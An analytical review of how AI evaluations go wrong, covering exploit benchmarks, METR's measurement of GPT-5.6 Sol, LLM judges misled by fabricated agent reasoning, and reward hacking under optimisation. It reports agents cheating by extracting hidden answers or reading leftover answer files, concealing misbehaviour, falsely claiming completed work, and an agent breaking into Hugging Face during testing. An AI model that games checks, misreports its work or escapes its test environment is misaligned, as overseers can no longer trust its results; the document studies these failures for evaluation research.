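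There is a strong case for using the broader count to estimate danger, because an attacker who wants control of a program doesn't care which flaw provides it. GPT-5.5 is 93 percent as successful as Mythos Preview by secrets obtained, but only 76 percent as successful by the judged score, so someone who used the judged score to decide which models need restrictions would underrate GPT-5.5 in particular. In some of the rejected runs, the agent audited the source code and found a new flaw without any description to guide it, which may well be a more worrying ability than the one the task was meant to test. The designers call the unintended solves an important sign of capability, and publishing both counts lets readers choose between them.

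The broader count has problems too, because it depends partly on how many other flaws the programs contain and how many of them a model remembers. In the main experiment, the designers had also switched off standard protections that make flaws harder to exploit. They then switched these on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, those of GPT-5.5 from 120 to 21 and those of GPT-5.4 from 54 to 3. This is the part of the study closest to real-world risk, but it starts from only the solves that the judge counted as successes. No equivalent figure exists for the 69 and 90 unintended solves, so the narrow definition of success carried over into the estimate it suits least.

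A method verdict also combines ability with instruction-following. An agent that could have used the specified flaw but took an easier route fails just like one that could not have used it. If there are no false passes, 157 is therefore a lower bound on the number of tasks that Mythos Preview could have solved as instructed. To find the actual number, an evaluator would have to block the other routes and rerun the tasks where the agent took them.

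Some tasks are also infeasible. A real flaw may let an attacker crash a program and do nothing more, and ExploitGym's designers do not have a known solution for every task. They estimated, in an email to the writer of *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, that 60 to 70 percent of the tasks are solvable with the protections off. On the remaining tasks, roughly 270 to 360, an agent can only fail or obtain the secret in a way that the judge should reject. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17 percent of all tasks but 25 to 29 percent of the solvable ones. The post raises the point because OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

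A test can avoid the question of whether an agent took the intended route by not having one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, without planting a way to attack it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, Astra found its own way in on all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A judge has no specified flaw to compare the attack with, but evaluators would still need to confirm that the agent attacked the simulated company and not the equipment running the test. They also can't say which skill the agent used, so a pass on Zero Energy is much more informative about how dangerous the agent is than about its ability to exploit any particular flaw.

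### CyberBinGym separates the two questions

*CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) handles the method differently. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 53 open-source projects. The agent receives two compiled versions of a program, from before and after a security repair, without the source code or a description of the flaw. It can compare the two to work out what the repair changed, then try to attack the older version.

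The benchmark has two scores, and a run can pass either one without the other. For the first, the agent must submit an input that triggers the flaw. A program runs the input on special builds of both versions, and the agent passes if the older version fails in the expected way and the repaired one does not. This score tests whether the agent found the specified flaw, and it needs no judge.

For the second score, the agent has to obtain a secret from a running copy of the older version. If the secret matches, people read the trajectory to confirm that the agent got it by exploiting the program. They reject runs in which the agent took the secret directly from the test environment or used the program's own feature for running commands. An agent that exploits a different flaw from the one the repair removed still passes.

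| Model | Found the flaw | Obtained the secret legitimately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 |

In two of its 20 successful attacks, GPT-5.6 submitted a triggering input that failed the first test. A single combined score would have had to count these two runs as either full successes or failures. Two scores show that the model gained control of the program without demonstrating the specified flaw.

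Wijayadi and colleagues did also ask how the agents found their way in, but they kept the answer out of the score. GPT-5.6 read the 26 successful trajectories and labelled the influence of the repair on each:

- In 17 runs, the comparison of the two versions pointed directly to the flaw that the agent exploited.
- In seven, it affected where the agent searched but did not identify that flaw.
- In two, the record did not connect the repair to the attack.

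In four of the seven, the agent decided that the flaw it had found through the repair was too weak and looked for another. ExploitGym's judge would probably have failed those four runs. Here, a labelling mistake misdescribes a run but takes no credit away from the agent. This is somewhat reassuring because the model that labelled the runs was also the agent in 20 of the 26.

The two benchmarks share 41 cases. According to ExploitGym's records, its agents captured a secret on 18 of them, while the agents in CyberBinGym succeeded on nine of those 18 and on none of the others. Most of this gap probably arises because ExploitGym gives agents the source code, a description and a working trigger. But the rules also differ, as the case of open62541, a communication library, shows. In both benchmarks the agent found a crash that gave it no control. The ExploitGym agent then found a separate flaw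 and used it to obtain the secret. ExploitGym's judge ruled that the documented flaw had played no part in the attack, so the run did not count as a success, though it would have under CyberBinGym's rule.

Using a judge instead of human readers saves a great deal of expert time when there are many runs. Wijayadi and colleagues had 26 successful runs, whereas ExploitGym had 575 runs with a captured secret. CyberBinGym's rule is also simpler to apply, because a reader only has to recognise whether the agent attacked the program at all. ExploitGym's judge has to trace which of several flaws an attack depended on, and even the two experts who labelled its validation runs could not settle one case.

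### One model, three time horizons

ExploitGym specified the permitted route before the runs began. Evaluators of general software tasks more often discover after a run that the agent took a shortcut, and must then decide what to do with the run. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR reports an agent's ability as a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task on which an agent should succeed half the time. Length means how long a human expert needs, not how long the agent takes. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of the successful attempts. It runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then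 fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50 percent.

If t is the time that a human expert needs, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An invented example with only two task lengths shows how sensitive h can be. An agent solves 80 percent of the two-hour tasks. If it also solves 40 percent of the 16-hour tasks, the curve through these two points crosses 50 percent at 10 hours. If it solves 60 percent of the 16-hour tasks, the crossing is at 38 hours, and if it solves 70 percent, at about 420 hours. Once an agent passes more than half of the longest tasks, the horizon lies beyond anything in the test, and small changes in how evaluators label a few long runs produce enormous changes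 in the result. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software. In one task it extracted hidden code containing the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The model's result depended on how METR treated these runs.

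| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method counts attempts judged to be cheating as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The higher figure is 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The two figures differ by a factor of about 24 because the time-horizon curve magnifies results on the longest tasks. In ExploitGym, the choice between the strict and the broad count changes Mythos Preview's result by a factor of only 1.4.

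The argument for counting unintended solves as successes is much weaker here than in ExploitGym. An agent that breaks into a program through the wrong flaw has still shown that it can break into programs, but finding the expected answer in the test environment shows little about whether an agent could have done the software task, even if it shows some ability to find weaknesses. Counting these runs as failures may understate the model's ability, since it may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Dropping them requires assuming that the remaining runs are a fair sample of what the model can do. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that carry the most information, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours.

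METR's labels have their own error rates. In its usual procedure, language models and a keyword search flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and settle any change of score. The reviewers therefore clear many honest runs that the automatic checks wrongly flag. They are less likely to correct a miss, because a cheating run that nobody flags stays in the data as an honest success. GPT-5.6 Sol also sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, which makes misses more likely, although METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought. Any undetected cheating would mean that even 11.3 hours is too high. METR adds that the instructions in the agent software and the wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have led to different figures for the same model.

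For these reasons METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still had to say whether the model was dangerous, so it used benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend. From these it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion rests partly on the developer's own numbers. OpenAI also had to approve the post under a confidentiality agreement, though METR says that the review did not change its conclusions. A later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

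## Can an agent's account of its own work change the verdict?

METR could look for cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs partly because it had the model's raw chain of thought. Many judges also receive the agent's reasoning, along with its actions and the screens it saw, on the assumption that it makes their verdicts more accurate. But the agent under test wrote that reasoning, which may be wrong.

Suppose a customer of the web shop asks the agent to reorder some coffee. The agent fills the basket and clicks "place order", and the page reloads with one new line near the top: "Payment declined. Your order has not been placed." The agent writes in its reasoning, "The order has gone through", and tells the customer so. The judge has a screenshot and a sentence that contradict each other. The error is one line on a crowded page, while the agent's sentence directly answers the question the judge has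 to decide. The judge writes that the agent placed the order as requested and returns a pass.

Relying on the agent's reasoning works well as long as it is mostly true. An action log may record only that the agent clicked element 1604, while the reasoning explains which button that was. When *Gaming the Judge* (2026) removed the reasoning from ordinary web runs, judges recognised fewer of the real successes, and one judge's recall fell by 13 points. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 human-labelled runs from the web, phones and desktop computers. Removing only the reasoning lowered the judges' accuracy by 1.8 points on average, and removing both the reasoning and the text of the actions lowered it by 7.2 points. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed each judge's accuracy by only two or three points, in no consistent direction.

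So the assumption holds on ordinary runs, although the gain from the reasoning is small. The same results show that these judges rely heavily on text, which is a weakness if the text is false.

### Same actions, different reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* tests whether an agent's account of its own work can change a judge's verdict. It uses 800 runs by web agents on 659 tasks, such as booking a hotel or finding a product. AgentRewardBench, the study by Lù and colleagues, supplied 300 of the runs, and the other 500 were new. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the agent's reasoning at every step, using only what the agent had seen up to that step, while the actions and screens stayed unchanged. New reasoning text cannot make a failed run successful, so a judge that changes its verdict on a failed run from fail to pass has made an error, probably because of the text.

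The rewriting took five forms. Two of them changed only how the reasoning sounded, and three changed its content.

| Rewriting | What changed in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Competence boosting | The tone became confident and decisive |
| Reflective reasoning | The agent appeared to think slowly and carefully |
| Progress fabrication | The text reported completed steps that never happened |
| Environment blaming | The text blamed invented faults in the website for the agent's detours |
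| Task reinterpretation | The text described a slightly different goal, which the actions seemed to serve |

Nine models served as judges: GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models. The published error rates imply that 360 of the 800 runs had failed. When the judges saw the original reasoning, the share of failed runs they passed ranged from 6 percent for o4-mini to 42 percent for Pixtral-12B, the weakest of the open models.

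Progress fabrication had the largest effect. GPT-4o's false pass rate rose by 27 points, from 29 percent to about 56 percent, and the model reversed 42 percent of the fail verdicts it had given before the rewriting. The rise of "up to 90%" in the abstract of *Gaming the Judge* is relative, meaning that GPT-4o's false pass rate almost doubled. o4-mini's rate rose by only 7.5 points, but it started so low that it still more than doubled. Environment blaming raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate by 7.8 points, an increase of about half. A confident tone typically added 5 to 10 points without any new claims, and the appearance of careful thought had the smallest effect.

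As a judge, GPT-4o passes about 92 percent of real successes. Under the formula for the reported pass rate, an agent that truly succeeds on 30 percent of tasks would score about 48 percent with its original reasoning, and about 67 percent if its failed runs contained fabricated progress. That 19-point difference comes entirely from the wording and would be enough to reorder most leaderboards.

A judge's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how easily an agent's account can mislead it. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost the same F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall (0.850 and 0.855), but GPT-4o was much easier to mislead. Trouble reading screenshots explains only part of the problem. When GPT-4o received written captions instead of the images, fabricated claims of progress still raised its false pass rate by 17.5 points.

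Some of the reversed verdicts are plain errors. In one run, the agent had to find the highest price paid for a high-rise apartment in San Francisco's Mission Bay in 2021. It found only the sale of an office complex and ended by asking whether to continue. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the run after the agent's reasoning was rewritten to sound confident. In a more debatable case, an agent searched a cruise company's site for trips through the Suez Canal and reported that it found none. After the rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the absence of such cruises as a valid outcome. Some people would agree if the site really had none, so part of the measured effect may come from tasks with unclear criteria.

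The labels are also uncertain. GPT-5 labeled the 500 new runs, and one person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with all of them. By the 3/n rule, the error rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. Wrong labels would distort the false pass rates both before and after the rewriting, so they probably matter less for the difference between the two.

### Warnings, rubrics and extra votes

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge about the problem. The researchers wrote a prompt that instructs the judge to base its decision on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. This is how much progress fabrication raised the false pass rate with and without the warning:

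| Judge | Standard prompt | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 points | 32 points |

The warning helped proportionally most when the judge was already fairly robust. The researchers also tried WebJudge's method, in which the judge first lists the key points a successful run must satisfy. This reduced the effect for some judges, but less consistently than the warning did.

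Giving the judge more votes or more reasoning helped modestly. Taking the majority of 32 votes instead of four reduced the relative rise in GPT-4o's false pass rate under progress fabrication from 93 to 84 percent, a difference of two or three points in the rate itself. Voting removed a larger share of the rise caused by a merely confident tone, reducing it from 23 to 15 percent. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000 cut its relative rise under progress fabrication from 36 to 22 percent.

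These remedies also made judges reject more real successes. The strongest ones, a strict warning and the removal of the reasoning, reduced the share of reversed verdicts by up to 30 to 40 percent in relative terms but lowered recall by 10 to 20 points. The researchers conclude that the remedies mostly make the judge stricter without improving its ability to tell real progress from invented progress. On a benchmark where nearly every run fails, a stricter judge may still give a more accurate score. On an easier benchmark, the lost successes could outweigh the false passes it prevents. Some evaluators withhold the reasoning from the judge, which removes the true explanations along with the false ones.

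### A rubric learned from labelled runs

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, used runs with known outcomes to automatically develop a rubric, a written list of criteria for the judge to apply. They hoped confident but unsuccessful agents would fool the resulting judge less often. Their main measure is the false pass rate. On τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, they took the true outcomes from the benchmark's check of the final database.

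The judge is Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model whose weights never change. Only the text of the rubric changes, in a repeated cycle:

1. The judge grades a few labelled runs using the current rubric, which at the start is a generic one.
2. A model receives the rubric and the runs that the judge got wrong, together with their true outcomes. It rewrites the rubric to describe evidence visible in the runs that would have led to the right verdicts.
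3. The judge tries the new rubric on 26 separate runs. After about 200 gradings in total, the rubric that agrees most often with the true outcomes becomes the final one.

The final rubric for τ-bench has five criteria, one of which requires the agent to fulfil the request with the customer's explicit confirmation. Quinn and colleagues compared it with the generic rubric on 62 new runs, of which 10 had succeeded and 52 had failed.

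| | Generic rubric | Learned rubric |
|---|---|---|
| False passes, out of 52 failures | 9 | 6 |
| False fails, out of 10 successes | 8 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 62 | 45 | 48 |
| Pass rate reported (true rate 16.1%) | 17.7% | 12.9% |

Quinn and colleagues say that the learned rubric credits failed runs "roughly half as often", but the number fell from nine to six, which is a drop of a third. That drop comes from the only three runs on which the two rubrics led to different verdicts. If the rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all go the same way a quarter of the time, so the result could easily be luck. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

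One of the three runs closely resembles the coffee order. The booking tool returned an error because the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer it had booked the flight. The judge passed this run with the generic rubric and failed it with the learned one. The main criterion it cited for the failure was whether the agent had verified the customer's identity, which has little to do with a rejected payment. The failing verdict was right, but the stated reason was doubtful, which weakens the claim that a readable rubric lets people see why a run failed.

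The gains are also small compared with the judge's other weaknesses. With either rubric, it missed eight of the ten real successes. Marking every run a failure would have been right on 52 of the 62, more often than the judge was with either rubric. On WebShop, where runs earn partial credit, the learned rubric ranked runs slightly better, but its scores were further from the true ones on average.

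Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter more, since a false pass lets a broken agent through and a false fail "merely costs a retry". That is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release an agent. For a benchmark score, both errors count, and here the generic rubric reported a pass rate closer to the true rate because its nine false passes roughly offset its eight false fails. The experiment used the same 7B model as both agent and judge, so a stronger judge might gain more from a learned rubric, or need one less.

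### Deception, honest mistakes and fluent style

A judge might pass the failed coffee order because someone wrote the reasoning to deceive it, because the agent misread the page and repeated the mistake in its reasoning, or because the reasoning sounds competent regardless of what it claims.

*Gaming the Judge* shows that researchers can deceive judges by rewriting an agent's reasoning after the run. This does not prove that any agent would write such reasoning unprompted. The result is still relevant to honest mistakes, because the judge reads the same false sentence whether the agent misread the page or a researcher invented the claim.

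The evidence on style is more mixed. The competence rewriting isolates style fairly well and had a real but smaller effect. The researchers also ran two live agents, both built on GPT-5-mini, on 50 web tasks, telling one to describe problems plainly and the other to sound confident and present problems as minor. The two agents succeeded about equally often, but the judges overstated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 points (GLM-4.1V) and 22.9 points (GPT-4o). This test mixes style with playing down problems, and the confident agent was again following instructions. Fluency without substance may have very little effect on judges. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test on a chat benchmark in which fixed persuasive answers that contained nothing about the task won less than 1 percent of comparisons.

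Many of the false reports in ordinary runs are probably honest mistakes. In an example from *GAUGE* (2026), a customer asks an agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders. The agent gets 12 of 13 tool calls right, misses one order and reports that the changes are complete. Two automated ratings put the customer's satisfaction at 7 out of 7 and a human panel put it at 5.5, but the database check gave the run zero.

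Larger collections of ordinary runs show the same kind of error. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, two-thirds of wrong verdicts were passes for incomplete tasks. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 11 percent of the failed runs overall, but 30 percent of those in a harder set, drawn mostly from runs on which human annotators had disagreed. Sun and colleagues blame the judges' reliance on the agent's narrative. Their removal tests show that this text affects the verdicts, but not that false claims in it caused these errors.

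Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested this explanation more directly on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 616 of 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming an action that the record contradicted. Five judges then had to tell such runs from real successes. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. The model rated a falsely reported run as more likely to have failed than a real success 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure was 58 percent with the closing message included and 61 percent with all of the agent's text removed.

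Removing the agents' claims should have helped more if those claims had been the main problem. The judges often could not tell from the tool outputs whether the agent had made the right change, and the agent's confident message was an additional problem. Advani also reports that judges were much surer of failure when the agent admitted it than when it claimed success. This is weak evidence of bias, since an admission of failure is good evidence that the run failed. Stronger evidence comes from a small test in which rewriting admissions of failure as confident claims of completion reversed the verdict in roughly 20 to 25 percent of cases.

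Agents do write false reports without being told to. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on reviewing sets of documents or code with ordinary coding tools. The prompts were neutral and asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In about half of those runs it claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another quarter it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file.

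Smyth and colleagues make no claim about intent. Their tasks were deliberately long and demanding, so the rates may be lower on others. They measured final reports to a user, not the reasoning between steps that *Gaming the Judge* rewrote. They also gave their judge a record of which files the agent had opened, so their results don't show how many of these false claims would have fooled a judge without that record.

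## What happens when a system is optimised against a judge?

A judge's error rates are measured on a fixed collection of runs. They can stop applying once the verdicts are used to choose or improve the runs, which happens in three ways. An agent may retry within a run until its work passes. A developer may change the agent's prompt or tools and keep whatever raises the score. Training may use the verdict as a reward, which makes the model more likely to produce whatever passed.

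### Retrying until something passes

Suppose a judge passes 5 percent of failed runs, and an agent makes 20 attempts at a task it cannot do. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the judge correctly fails all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The chance that at least one failure passes is therefore

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

On a benchmark made up entirely of impossible tasks, this agent would score 64 percent.

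On tasks the agent can sometimes complete, retrying also produces real successes. Suppose the agent succeeds on 10 percent of attempts, and the judge passes 95 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures. Each attempt then has a 9.5 percent chance of a correct pass and a 4.5 percent chance of a false one. With a single attempt per task, the score would be 14 percent and the true success rate 10 percent. If the agent instead makes up to 20 attempts and stops at its first pass, it will succeed on about 65 percent of tasks and get a false pass on about 31 percent. Retrying makes the agent much more useful, but the score now overstates its success by 31 points instead of 4.

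Real attempts are rarely independent, which can lower or raise the chance of a false pass. If the judge's mistakes come from the task, such as an ambiguous instruction that it misreads every time, the same 5 percent of tasks falsely pass on every attempt and the others never do. Twenty attempts then produce no more false passes than one. But if the agent learns why the judge rejected its work, it can tailor later attempts to the judge. If each rejection raises the chance of a false pass by one percentage point, from 5 percent on the first attempt to 24 percent on the twentieth, the chance of at least one false pass is 96 percent.

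### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from its goal when someone optimises it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant needs only noise. The proxy, meaning the score that people use to choose, equals the truth plus a random error, so choosing the highest proxy also favours lucky errors. If truth and error are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero, the expected truth behind a proxy score of m is

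E[truth | proxy = m] = μ + (m − μ) × V(truth) / (V(truth) + V(noise))

where μ is the average truth among the candidates and V is a variance. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a prompt. Their true success rates average 40 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points, and chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The fraction is 9 / (9 + 25), or about 0.26. The best of the 20 scores will typically be about 51 percent, but only about a quarter of its 11-point lead is real, so the expected true rate is about 43 percent. The developer should still choose that version, since it is probably better than the average one. The mistake would be to publish 51 percent without testing the chosen version again on fresh runs.

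The extremal variant occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for. A judge may have a similar limit. Among ordinary web agents, those that write more detailed final reports might well do more thorough work, so a judge that favours detail would usually be right. If a developer tunes an agent until its reports are far longer than any in the judge's validation set, the extra detail may no longer indicate more thorough work.

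In the causal variant, a developer changes a sign of success instead of what causes success. For example, the developer might notice that successful shop runs usually end with the agent reloading the order page and writing "I have checked the new address". If the developer then tells the agent to end every run with that sentence, the pass rate may rise even though the agent checks the address no more often.

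The adversarial variant involves another party with its own aims. For example, a company that wants to top a leaderboard might privately test many versions of its agent against the benchmark's known judge and submit the one that scores highest. Manheim and Garrabrant also include incentives that backfire, as in the possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

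Regressional noise alone exaggerates progress, but choosing higher scores still improves true quality on average. The other variants of Goodhart's law can make true quality worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal, with rare but very large gaps making harm more likely. A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it has such gaps.

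### A prompt optimiser attached to a judge

Developers can automate the tuning by having a second model rewrite the agent's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such loops in production, mostly for contract review and compliance checks. In each round, the agent attempts a set of cases, the scorer grades them, and an optimiser rewrites the prompt in response to the failures. The loop keeps a change if the score does not fall. A related loop rewrote the instructions of a judge that rates code quality from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. The ten test suites had between 9 and 100 cases.

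Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, though the paper's list has twelve entries, and sorts them into four classes.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | The judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that never released memory, and a human expert gave it 1 |
| Faults in the metric or the grading software | When the software could not read a rating, it silently recorded a 3 |
| Errors in the reference labels | A data-processing bug labelled a contract without required tax clauses as compliant |
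| Reward hacking | The optimiser filled the agent's explanations with terms that the judge favoured |

In a one-off evaluation, these faults would have produced some wrong scores, but the loop turned them into changes to the system. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the code judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software recorded 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's scattered ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop adopted the empty rubric. In another case, the wrong label meant that the agent's correct objection to the missing tax clauses counted as a false alarm, so the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

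The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of terms that the judge rewarded, although nobody had directed it to those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. This resembles the causal variant, since good explanations probably did tend to use those terms, but adding them did not make an explanation good.

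In early runs, the agents also found a way to score without doing the work, because they could read files left over from previous evaluations, including the expected answers. They scored 100 percent on all six affected suites, while clean runs of the same suites scored between 35.3 and 88.9 percent. On the 47 contract cases, the clean score was 68.1 percent. The cheating came to light because the agents passed a faulty case whose reference answer required them to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do.

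Wahi first tried to improve the code judge by rewriting its rubric. Over four rounds, exact agreement with the reference ratings never rose above the original 46.3 percent. Wahi then required the judge to write its reasons before its score instead of after, and agreement rose from 42.6 to 51.9 percent. Wahi concludes that restricting a judge works better than instructing it. The evidence for this is thin, because with 54 code directories, the judge matched the reference rating on only five more than in the previous round and three more than with the original rubric. For 39 of the 54, the reference rating came from a model calibrated on human ratings, not from a person.

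Wahi's main remedy was to stop giving the judge the final word, using five guardrails:

1. Agents run in isolated environments without access to earlier results.
2. Separate models diagnose failures, write changes and review them, and none of them can apply a change or read files.
3. Fixed checks reject a change that is too large, tells the agent to use outside tools or breaks the output format. The reviewing model cannot overrule them.
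4. The optimiser never sees a held-back share of the cases.
5. Each suite includes a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score triggers an audit.

Over roughly 50 rounds, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six were reversals of changes that the reviewing model had approved but that then lowered the score, in one suite from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. Most of the others came from the fixed checks. One of the 13 was the deleted rubric, though Wahi says a person caught it.

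These guardrails can still let through a change that exploits the judge. The test that reverses bad changes uses the measured pass rate, which depends on a judge on several suites. Such a change raises the rate, so the loop keeps it unless the reviewing model rejects it. Wahi admits that the reviewing model, which is also a language model, has the same weaknesses. It can reject a change up to three times, and the optimiser retains its objections. Wahi notes that a change accepted on the third attempt "may simply be better targeted" at the reviewer, which is again the problem of non-independent attempts.

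The best sign of real improvement comes from the largest suite, where one pass of optimisation raised the score by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-back cases. But a 10.5-point gain on 19 cases is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. Wahi had no comparison loop without guardrails, used a single family of models, and cannot release the system. The paper is good evidence that these failures occur in practice, but not of how common they are or how much the guardrails help.

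### Verdicts as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scorer rewards them, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when the scorer is imperfect. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large scoring model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller models to imitate it, then optimised answers against the imitations. As optimisation continued, the large model's scores for the answers first rose and then fell.

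One of their methods was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, much like a developer who keeps the best of many versions. The true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after tests with n up to 1,000, and it also fitted later tests with n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with βd replaced by β log d. Larger imitation models and more training data raised the true score, whereas a penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping early.

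Judges that grade against a written rubric can produce the same pattern. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. A judge, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B depending on the run, marked each rubric criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and asked three leading models whether the answers met them. The table gives the share that all three rejected.

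| Judge used for training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39 to 65 percent | rose from 63 to 75 percent |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15 and 21 percent | stayed between 19 and 28 percent |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the three models on 82.9 percent of medical criteria, but by the end, about two-thirds of the new credit it gave was wrong. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge was still improving at the end.

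The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated claims as stated, or accepted the right general topic in place of the precise claim. These proportions barely changed during training, so training mostly made the same kinds of mistakes more frequent.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise tends to average out over many answers, but bias keeps rewarding the same features, such as length or an answer's claims about its own quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias would shift the true score's curve without bending it downwards, so the bias must grow as the model changes for the true score to fall. In its tests on ResearchQA, a set of research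 questions, the true score as measured by a stronger judge fell 22 points from its peak while the training score kept rising. It proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each step, so that a fixed template gains less reward.

Using a stronger judge does not fix a poor rubric. In the work by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger judge. Judges without the rubric preferred the original, untrained model on 78.4 percent of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect training rewards. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubric mostly rewarded the presence of content, so the judge could apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers.

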